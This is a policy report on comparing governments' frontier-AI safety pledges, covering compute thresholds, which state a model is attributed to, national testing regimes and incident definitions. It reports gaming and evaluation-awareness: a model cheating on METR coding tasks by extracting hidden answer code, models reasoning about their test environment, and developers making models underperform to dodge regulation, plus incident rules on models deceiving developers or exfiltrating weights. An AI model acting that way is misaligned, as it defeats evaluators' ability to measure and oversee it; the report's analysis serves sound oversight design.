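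Capability tests measure danger more directly than training compute does. A second study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes scoring models on a range of benchmarks, combining the scores statistically into one measure, and comparing the result with that of a reference model chosen by the regulator. This would catch a capable distilled model trained with little compute. But regulators can't run the tests until there is a model to test, benchmarks go out of date, and a developer that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to make its model score badly. Capability tests therefore work better as a second stage than as a first.

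Developer size is even easier to measure than compute, since companies already have to calculate their revenue. A revenue threshold also spares universities and small businesses. But revenue shows whether a company can afford to comply, not how dangerous its model is. A supermarket chain with a modest chatbot has more revenue than many AI laboratories. California sensibly uses revenue to add duties for developers that have already crossed the compute threshold.

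The third option is to keep compute but let a technical body revise the threshold. Under the treaty draft, the head of the international agency could change the limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless a 15-member council approved it. The EU has a slower process, in which the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art (AI Act, ai-act-law.eu). The delay in Brussels suggests that the power to revise a threshold needs to come with a deadline for deciding whether to do so.

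Frequent revision makes planning harder for developers, because one that starts a six-month training run needs to know which rules will apply when it finishes. And if every country revises its own threshold on its own schedule, outsiders will struggle to compare them even when they all start at 10²⁶. A shared technical body would avoid this, but governments could begin more simply, with a common counting method and an annual review.

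A usable pledge might read: "From January 2028, our safety institute will test every model released here that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting those used for reinforcement learning and to generate non-public synthetic data. It will also test distilled models that match a reference model on agreed benchmarks. Each January we will review the threshold and publish how many models exceeded the old threshold and how many exceeded the new one."

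## Which state should a frontier model be counted under?

A government that promises to test every model above a compute threshold also has to specify whose models it means. It could mean models that companies train on its territory, models that its own companies develop, or models on sale to its residents. These are three different attribution rules, and they can assign one model to three different states. (Incidents that cross borders raise the same problem.)

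### The rules that governments already use

The European Union counts models by market. Its AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever they are based. Future of Life Institute's *Article 2* defines placing a model on the market as making it available there for the first time. The Act also covers foreign companies that build AI systems, meaning products based on models, if the system's output is for use in the Union.

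The United States assigns computing to a country by headquarters in one part of its latest chip export rule and by location in another. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, put the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), into effect on 19 November 2026. It controls chips, not models, and isn't a safety pledge, but it shows how a government can decide whose computing it is dealing with.

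Under the headquarters part, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a group of arms-embargoed countries that includes China. It makes no difference which foreign country the data centre is in.

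The licence requirement starts at 12 million units of "total processing performance". An Nvidia H100 chip has about 15,800 units, which is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second (989) multiplied by the 16 bits in each number. The limit is therefore about 750 H100s. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) gives the same figure, citing TechCrunch. At 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s would take about 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the European threshold for systemic risk.

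The location part requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use. This is the closest current law comes to counting models by place of training, since training happens where the chips are. But the licence requirement doesn't apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports. An American cloud company could therefore receive chips in Malaysia without the licence a Malaysian company would need for the same chips.

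WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this exemption does not cover the headquarters part. If the American company's Malaysian data centre rented more than 750 of those chips to a Chinese developer, it would still need a licence.

BIS had earlier tried a fourth approach, based on where the chips came from. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled the weights (the learned parameters) of the most advanced closed models, starting with those trained using at least 10²⁶ operations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that this included some models produced abroad on chips made with American technology. BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. If pledges used chip origin, nearly every frontier model would be counted under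 the United States, and other governments would have almost no models to make pledges about.

### One model in three countries

Suppose an American company trains a frontier model in a Norwegian data centre and sells access to it in the EU. Norway, the United States and the EU each promise to test "our frontier models". The table gives two ways each could define that phrase.

| Government | Broad definition | Covered? | Narrow definition | Covered? |
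| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Norway | Models trained in Norway | Yes | Models that Norwegian companies train in Norway | No |
| United States | Models that American companies develop | Yes | Models that American companies train in the United States | No |
| European Union | Models on sale in the EU | Yes | Models that European companies sell in the EU | No |

Under the broad definitions, three governments would each report testing the same model, and a careless reader would count three models. Under the narrow ones, all three could keep their promises without anyone testing the model. None of the narrow definitions looks like an obvious attempt to cheat. A Norwegian minister, for example, could reasonably argue that her country only rents out the building and the electricity.

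The errors grow with the number of models. Suppose the EU tests eight models on its market, five of which are American. The United States tests those five and one more that its developer hasn't released in Europe. Norway tests two of the five, because a developer trained them there. The three governments would report 8 + 6 + 2 = 16 models tested, but there are only nine different models.

Gaps are more harmful than double counting. If three institutes test the same model, only the published total is wrong, and they may find more faults than one would. With a gap, a dangerous model could reach the public without any government having examined it. Narrowing the definitions until nothing overlaps would be a bad way to fix the total, because it could create gaps.

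### Hard cases

#### Rented computing

A developer can train a model in a rented data centre in another country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips appeared to be free to rent time on them elsewhere, particularly in Southeast Asia. If pledges counted models by place of training, a model that a Chinese company trained on rented chips in Malaysia would count as Malaysian, even if the Malaysian government did not know it existed. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia will make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use. These disclosures would help the government find large data centres but not identify the models that customers train in them.

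Counting by developer avoids this, provided that a developer can't escape the count by having a contractor train its models. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS's new licence requirement also applies when a data centre serves a customer from elsewhere that is training models for a Chinese company. A pledge would need a similar clause.

Developers can also split a training run between countries. Assigning the model to the country with the largest share of the operations would be a better test than requiring more than half, because no country would qualify under a majority rule if the run were split 40%, 35% and 25% between three countries.

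#### Subsidiaries and joint ventures

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and an American parent, Alphabet. Its models could be counted as British, based on the laboratory's headquarters, or American, based on the ultimate parent's. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses both tests for Chinese companies, so that they can't avoid its chip controls through a foreign subsidiary or parent. Its May 2026 guidance confirmed that the existing controls apply to these companies' subsidiaries wherever they are (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). But using both tests for pledges would count DeepMind's models twice. The ultimate parent is the better test, because a company can open a foreign subsidiary far more easily than it can move its whole group.

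A joint venture owned equally by an American and an Emirati company has no single ultimate parent. BIS expects exporters to find out who controls a data centre's customers as well as who owns them. If the same test were applied to the joint venture and one partner appointed the managers, the model would be counted under that partner's state. If the partners share control, the two governments would have to agree on which of them reports the model.

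#### Open models modified abroad

Suppose a French company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and releases it for anyone to download, and an Indian company trains it further. Under the one-third rule in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the French company would still be the model's provider if the Indian company added 6 × 10²⁴ operations (20% of the original training). If it added 1.2 × 10²⁵ (40%), the Indian company would be the provider, though Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that its duties would cover only the modifications.

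A one-third threshold is sensible for large improvements, but it misses cases where someone removes a model's safeguards with a tiny amount of further training. If pledges used the same rule, the French government would get credit for testing a model whose dangerous version it had never seen. It would be better to count the original model under France and list significant variants beneath it, including any without safeguards, with a record of who made each one and whether anyone had tested it.

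European law also assigns responsibility for models whose developers have ruled out the European market. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that when another company builds a model into its product, the original developer remains responsible for the model unless it has explicitly excluded the EU market. If it has, the company that brings the product to Europe becomes the provider and is responsible for the model.

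#### Models that never leave the company

Companies use some models internally for months before release, and may never release others. The market rule mostly does not cover these models, because duties under the AI Act begin when a provider first makes a model available in the Union. According to Orrick, the Commission had promised to clarify what developers must do before then, but its guidelines contained no significant explanation.

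Only a rule based on where a model was trained or who developed it can reliably cover models used only internally. California's SB 53 is based on the developer. It requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A state hosting the data centre would find internal models harder to oversee, since it can see that chips are running but usually not what the resulting model can do.

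### How climate accounting divided up emissions

Climate negotiators faced a similar choice and mostly settled it by territory, so the emissions from Chinese steel sold to Britain count as Chinese. Economists also produce consumption-based accounts, which assign them to Britain:

consumption-based emissions = territorial emissions − emissions from making exports + emissions from making imports

If a country emits 100 million tonnes, 30 million of them from making exports, and its imports caused 50 million tonnes of emissions abroad, its consumption-based total is 120 million tonnes (100 − 30 + 50).

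The choice matters a great deal for some countries. In recent estimates from the Global Carbon Project, a network of scientists that tracks carbon dioxide, counting emissions by consumption roughly triples Switzerland's total and raises Britain's by around two-fifths. It raises the American total by about a tenth and lowers China's by about the same proportion. Britain's cuts since 1990 also look smaller, because some of the industry it lost moved to countries that now export to it.

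But the world total is the same either way, because each tonne subtracted from one country is added to another. The training rule and the developer rule could work like this for AI, because each can assign every model to exactly one state. The market rule can't, because a hundred countries can use the same model at the same time, whereas a tonne of steel has one buyer. Even if every government adopted the market rule in identical words, their totals would still count most models many times over.

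Emissions from international flights and voyages were harder to assign. In 1996 the climate convention's technical advisers considered eight options, including the country that sold the fuel, the nationality of the airline or shipping company, and the place of departure or arrival. Governments never agreed on one. Under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, industrialised countries were to limit these emissions through the UN agencies for aviation and shipping. Countries still report them separately from their national totals. They amount to a little over a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about 3% of the world's emissions.

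Governments couldn't agree on how to assign shipping emissions to countries, and Singapore's case shows why. Ships bought about 55 million tonnes of fuel there in 2024, which would produce roughly 170 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Singapore's own emissions are only about 60 million tonnes a year, so counting by fuel sales would almost quadruple its total. Norway might similarly object to being assigned every model that foreign companies train on its cheap hydropower.

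Climate negotiators did not assign the emissions to any country, but anyone can still look up the amount and add it to the world total. If three national pledges each left out a frontier model, it would not be recorded anywhere.

### Do state laws count as national pledges?

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on frontier models, but it could be credited with the laws of California, New York and Illinois. National emissions inventories include the effects of state policy automatically. If California closes a gas plant, US emissions fall, even if the federal government opposes the closure. AI has no such inventory, so governments would have to decide what to count.

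A factual report on the United States should include state laws, because they bind some of the world's most important developers. But it should count their effects only once, so a single safety framework that a company writes to satisfy three states should count as one framework.

A pledge is different, because it is a promise about the future and the federal government doesn't control state legislatures. In December 2025 President Trump even ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It would be perverse to credit the federal government with laws it was trying to overturn.

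A reasonable test of whether a state law counts toward a national pledge is whether the national government would make up the shortfall if the state repealed it. Suppose the federal government pledged that every large American developer would publish a safety framework, and relied on California to enforce this through SB 53. If California repealed the law, the federal government would have to replace it or break its pledge, so SB 53 could count toward it.

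#### EU members

EU members have the reverse problem, because the law is made at EU level. The AI Act applies directly in all 27 countries, and the Commission is solely responsible for enforcing the Act's rules on general-purpose models. France, Finland and the Netherlands all signed the Paris Call. If each promised that providers would evaluate the riskiest models on its market, the three pledges would describe a single duty that the Commission already enforces.

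Under the Paris Agreement, the EU and its members submit one joint climate pledge. EU law then divides part of the work between them by setting national 2030 targets for emissions from transport, buildings, farming and some other sectors. These targets range from a 10% cut from 2005 levels in Bulgaria to 50% in countries such as Germany and Sweden. Governments can't divide the testing of one model among 27 countries in this way, so the EU should report the AI Act once, and members should pledge only what they add, such as money for a national institute or tests that the Act doesn't require.

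### Choosing one reporting state

The simplest remedy is for every government to use the same primary rule, and the best candidate is to count a model under the state where the developer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. This rule assigns nearly every model to one state, covers internal models, and identifies a government with real power over the company. But most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so most other countries would have no models to report. The rule would also depend heavily on the US and Chinese governments, neither of which signed the Paris Call.

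Another option is to share responsibility. Norway, the United States and the EU could each claim a third of the model in the example, which would make the total correct. But a third of a tested model is a strange thing to report, and three governments that share a duty may each wait for the others to act. Sharing works better for testing. The British and American institutes jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024, and both could fairly take credit as long as the model was counted only once.

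A public register would count each model once while letting states share the work. Governments already do something similar for satellites. Under UN space treaties, a state counts as a launching state if it launches an object, arranges for someone else to launch it, or provides the territory or facility for the launch. A satellite can therefore have several launching states, which are jointly liable for damage but must agree on which one registers it.

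For each frontier model, the register would list the developer, the main place of training, the markets where it is sold, and one reporting state. It would also list every government that had tested it. The reporting state would include the model in its total, and the other governments would record their tests as contributions. A company could list an internal model under a code name, with the details available only to the governments concerned.

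The main danger is that developers would seek a lenient reporting state, as shipowners do when they register vessels in Panama or Liberia. Using the ultimate parent's headquarters as the default would make this harder, and other governments should remain free to run their own tests. The register would also need a rule for states that refuse to take part. If the United States declined to report the model in the example, the duty could pass to the EU, which has legal power over anyone selling there, and then to Norway as the host. If all three refused, the register should still list the model as unassigned, as climate inventories do with shipping fuel, so everyone could see that no government had accepted responsibility for it.

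## When are two countries' pledges to test frontier models the same pledge?

A public register could show which governments had tested a model, but not how thoroughly. Two institutes could both truthfully report that they had tested a model before release, even if one spent a month trying to make it help design a virus and the other asked it a few hundred questions in an afternoon.

### What a testing pledge leaves open

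Suppose States J and K both promise to "test frontier models before release". That wording leaves each of them at least eight choices:

| Choice | State J | State K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which models | Any that developers volunteer | Every model above 10²⁶ operations |
| At what stage | The day before public release | Before anyone outside the company uses it |
| By whom | The developer, which sends in a report | A government institute |
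| For which risks | Offensive language | Cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control |
| Time and access | Two days with the public chatbot | Six weeks, with the model's private reasoning visible |
| Safeguards | On | On, then off |
| Effort | One attempt at each task | Fifty attempts, with tools and expert help |
| If the model fails | The developer gets a letter | The government can delay release |

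K's pledge is stronger in every row, so an outsider can tell without a common unit that K has promised more. If J could delay a release and K could not, the outsider would have to decide which rows mattered most.

Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. A test with safeguards on measures what an ordinary user could get out of the model, while a test with them off measures what the model could do for somebody who got past them. Getting past them is often easy once people can download the model. A model might answer 2 out of 100 dangerous questions with safeguards on and 70 with them off, and both results would be correct.

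Testing effort matters just as much. If a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a test network on each independent attempt, it will usually fail on a single attempt, but it has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty. An institute that tries once could therefore report that the model can't break in, when fifty attempts would probably have shown that it can.

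### What governments do now

#### Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release only when developers let it. It has no legal right to see a model and no power to stop its release. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warns that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access nor action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

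In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, but Anthropic did not provide Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The institute regained access after 17 days, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

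Britain's ability to keep a pledge to test every frontier model before release would have depended on decisions by the US government and AI companies in San Francisco. Britain could have been sure of keeping a pledge to test every model that developers shared, but it would have met that pledge even if they shared none.

#### The United States

The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supplied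 versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

Outsiders now see very little of this work. By November, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head, and the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

President Trump added a second scheme in June 2026 through an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. Access for a single day would also fit this wording.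 The order rules out using the scheme to create compulsory licences or clearance.

The White House said in August that it had finished the detailed framework, but it had not disclosed the document, the test metrics or the start date, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

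The US government has also intervened by means other than voluntary testing. CNA reports in *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* that the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. An American pledge that described only the testing agreements would understate the government's power to intervene, though no one could predict such interventions from a published rule.

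#### The European Union

The AI Act requires developers to evaluate any model that poses systemic risk, including through adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make it misbehave). The Commission's AI Office can run its own evaluations but doesn't have to test each model. If a European official said "we test frontier models", they would mostly mean that the EU requires companies to test them.

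The details are in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show that they comply with the Act in some other way. The Code covers four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Under the Code, testers should try about as hard as a realistic attacker would and have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Its guideline for adequate testing time is at least 20 working days for most tests. Developers should also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

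Each developer still sets the level of risk it will accept. The full reports go to the AI Office, so the public sees summaries at most.

#### China

Since August 2023, China has required a security assessment and a filing for generative AI services that are open to the public and could influence public opinion. The provider carries out the assessment or hires someone else to do it, and the internet regulator's local offices check the service before it can launch. Companies that only use a model internally do not have to file.

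The technical standard for these assessments is unusually precise. It lists 31 risks and calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Assessors sample at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of sampled questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of sampled questions that it should answer.

Most of the 31 risks concern content, such as political speech that the government forbids, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Official guidance also discusses weapons and loss of control, but doesn't set a comparable pass mark for them. China could truthfully claim to check nearly every public chatbot before launch, a claim neither Britain nor the United States can make. It could still learn little from those checks about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

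#### The four arrangements compared

| | Britain's institute | American centre | EU law and Code | Chinese filing rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis | Voluntary | Voluntary | Law compulsory, Code voluntary | Compulsory |
| Which models | Those that developers share | Those that developers share | Models posing systemic risk | Public services that could influence opinion |
| Stage | Mostly before release | Before and after release | Before sale and afterwards | Before launch |
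| By whom | The institute | The centre and other agencies | The developer, often with outside evaluators | The provider, then the regulator |
| Risks | Cyber, chemical and biological, loss of control | National security | The Code's four risks | Mostly content |
| Time and access | Terms unpublished | Terms unpublished | Code suggests at least 20 working days | No published minimum |
| Safeguards | On or off, by agreement | Often reduced or removed | Includes the version with fewest | On |
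| Effort | No published minimum | No published minimum | Match a realistic attacker | At least 1,000 questions |
| If the model fails | Advice to the developer | Advice to the developer | Commission can restrict or withdraw it | No launch |
| What the public sees | Some findings | Nothing recent | Summaries at most | A list of approved services |

None of the four is ahead in every row. The EU and China can compel companies, while government staff in Britain and the United States run the tests for the most dangerous capabilities.

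Legislators in both countries want to make testing compulsory. The Commons committee recommends a separate regulator that could delay or prohibit a release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. In Congress, a bill introduced on 10 November would require developers to give the NSA 30 days to review a model, with a possible extension of 30 more. A developer could go ahead if the government missed the deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If the NSA were understaffed, a model could therefore be released after 60 days without a completed review.

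### One model with three scores

Even if every government adopted State K's pledge word for word, their test results could still differ, because a score also depends on how testers mark the answers.

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI, had this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR tests models on more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. From the results, it estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length means the time a skilled person would need, not the time the model runs.

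Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in its usual set-up. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR could treat such attempts in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
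| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The rule for scoring cheating can change the result. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a 20-hour task, succeeding honestly in four, failing in three and cheating in three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% (four out of seven) if the tester discards those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. So the model's time horizon is below 20 hours under the first rule and above it under the other two. Discarding attempts also left METR with no data for several of its long tasks, which is partly why the middle estimate is so uncertain.

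Suppose two governments each pledge to restrict any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. The government that discards cheating attempts would restrict Sol, but the one that counts them as failures would not.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond existing models. That seems reasonable, but it was a judgement, and another evaluator might have reached a different one. Counting cheating as failure makes sense when testing whether a model will do honest work. But the ability to find hidden answers is itself a safety concern, so an institute should publish the cheating rate next to the score.

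The report also shows why "by whom" is hard to answer. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information.

### One model under two test set-ups

The software around a model can matter even more than the marking. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two September 2026 scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

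A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, and the Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses differ in what the model can remember. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to condense long conversations so that they still fit in its context window.

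The choice of harness mattered more than the model's reasoning effort. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The run was also cheaper, at about $23,000 compared with $26,000. In July, OpenAI reported a similar finding for GPT-5.6 Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

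TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how people then carelessly compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same mistake. The fair comparison was between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure danger, but institutes also need a harness to test whether a model can hack into a network. Two institutes using different harnesses could easily put the same model on opposite sides of a danger threshold. A common harness is better for comparing models because each faces the same conditions, but judging danger requires the strongest available harness, since a competent criminal would use it. Institutes should therefore run both, and ARC Prize now plans to report both sets of scores.

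### What the joint tests found

National institutes have tried three times to test models together, through the network now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

| Results published | Models | Tasks | Languages | Leaders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) | General knowledge, sticking to facts in a given text, and multilingual ability | Several | United States, Britain, Singapore |
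| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 | Refusing requests involving crime, privacy or intellectual property, and resisting attempts to bypass safeguards | Ten, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu | Singapore, Japan, Britain |
| July 2025 | A mix of open and closed models | Agents handling sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks | Several | Britain, Singapore, Japan |

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes a proof-of-concept exercise from November 2024. Even with one model and familiar questions, small differences in method and the choice of company hosting the model changed the results. Hosts can run the same model with different default settings, so two institutes that both test "Llama 3.1" may be testing slightly different systems.

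For the exercise published in February 2025, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. The models' safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The results also depended on whether an AI or a human marked the answers, because their marks sometimes differed. Besides the three leaders, institutes or government offices from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025).

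The July 2025 exercise tested agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools. The institutes focused more on how to run such tests than on the scores. Agents are harder to grade because the final answer may not show the steps that led to it. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books the right flight but makes a huge mistake in an earlier step. An institute that checks only the booking would pass this agent, but one that reads the whole record would fail it.

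These exercises are encouraging, but they are not yet a system for testing new frontier models. The two from 2025 did not list the United States as a participant, and China took part in none of them. The exercises do suggest a useful role for countries without large developers. A Kenyan pledge to test models in Kiswahili would add information that more English tests in London could not, so pledges of this kind are easier to add together than most.

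### A minimum wording

A comparable pledge has to settle all eight choices, and also say how the institute will mark and report the results. It might read:

> From January 2028, our institute will test every model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and is assigned to us on the shared register. Testing will begin at least 30 days before anyone outside the developer receives the model. The institute will test for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, with safeguards on and off. It will run a shared set of tasks in a common harness, then in the strongest harness it can build. For each model it will publish the days of access, the staff hours, the number of attempts per task and the rate of cheating. If a model crosses a danger level we have published in advance, its developer may not release it until a named minister approves the release and publicly gives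 reasons. Each January we will publish how many models qualified, how many we tested and how many their developers withheld.

The numbers are placeholders, and the text would need another clause to cover models that companies use only internally. But two governments that signed this text would have made nearly the same promise, and if one fell short, outsiders could see which part it had not met.

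No government could sign this pledge today without changing its laws or practices. Britain would need a law that guarantees access to models and lets it delay releases. The United States would need one too, and would have to start publishing again. The EU would have to use the AI Office's power to test routinely, and China would have to extend its assessments well beyond content. A government that wasn't ready could sign with stated exceptions, such as "no power to delay release", which would be more informative than a vague promise with no exceptions.

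#### Would the tests go out of date?

Uniform tests become outdated quickly. On the Standard harness, OpenAI's best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between one flagship model and the next, and METR's tasks could no longer measure Sol reliably. If governments had written either test into a pledge in 2025, that test would already need replacing.

This is a decisive objection to a pledge that names a particular benchmark. The wording above mostly fixes the conditions of testing, such as time, access and safeguards, and lets the institutes choose the tasks. They could replace a third of the shared tasks each year and keep scores comparable by testing one model on both the old and new sets. If that model scored 80% on the old set and 50% on the new one, a later model that scored 65% on the new set would be more capable than the first, even if nobody tested it on the old set.

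The conditions will also become outdated, but more slowly. Thirty days may be too short for an agent that works on a single task for a week, and a new kind of danger might not fit any of the listed risks. An annual review would be enough to address most of these problems.

#### Would developers train to the test?

Developers who know the questions can teach a model to refuse exactly those, and it may still answer the same request in different words.

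The United States classifies its test to protect the questions, but this also prevents anyone else from checking whether they are any good. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its errors. The problem is even worse for foreign governments, which can't tell whether the American test resembles their own.

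Institutes can keep the questions secret and publish everything else. A developer gains little it can exploit by learning that testers had 30 days and made fifty attempts at each task. The institutes could share live questions with one another in confidence and publish them once they are retired, so that outsiders could judge how demanding the questions were. They would also have to keep live questions off the developer's servers, which record whatever testers type. CAISI's agreements already allow testing in classified facilities, which would solve this problem if the developer agreed to install the model there.

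Even then, a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. METR found that Sol often reasoned about its test environment, and published details of the common harness could make tests easier to recognise. The institutes' second round of tests would give some protection against this, because each institute would build its own harness and not describe it in full.

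## What counts as an AI incident, and how soon must it be reported?

Testing before release won't catch every dangerous behaviour, so governments also need to hear about problems that appear later. State C, one of the three invented states from the start of this report, promised that its developers would report serious incidents within 72 hours. Unlike most of the summit clauses, this pledge contains a number. But it doesn't define a serious incident or specify when the 72 hours begin, and real laws differ widely on both.

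### What each definition covers

The broadest definitions are in the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024). (The OECD is a club of mostly rich countries that sets many common standards.) An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or damage to health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
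- a breach of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms, so it includes near misses.

The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers similar types of harm but sets a higher threshold. Damage to health, property or the environment must be serious, and disruption of critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible. A power cut that engineers fix within a day might not qualify. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights and cases where a model copies out its own weights.

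California's definition is much narrower. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

- Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident.
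- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such deception.

Stealing all of a frontier model's weights would not be a reportable incident if nobody got hurt. California's definition for whistleblowers, reproduced by FindLaw, is slightly broader and also covers theft of weights that leads to property damage.

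New York's first definition was broader. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, a "safety incident" included events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model acting without a user's request. The legislature has since replaced that text with one that uses California's term and closely follows California's definition.

China's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, cover harm to networks, information systems or data, whether or not AI is involved. The harm must exceed certain thresholds, such as a leak of personal information about more than a million people. A break-in by an AI agent could qualify, but a chatbot helping someone make a poison would not.

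| Definition | Near misses | Loss of control without injury | Harm during internal use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OECD incident | No | Only if it causes another listed harm | Yes |
| OECD hazard | Yes | Yes, if harm could plausibly follow | Yes, for near misses |
| EU serious incident | No | Only if it causes another listed harm | Unclear before release |
| EU Code of Practice | Only as background in a report | If it causes a serious cybersecurity breach | Unclear before release |
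| California | Only deception of the developer | Only deception of the developer | Yes |
| New York, from 2027 | Only deception of the developer | Only deception of the developer | Yes |
| China | No | If it harms a network or data enough | If it harms a network or data enough |

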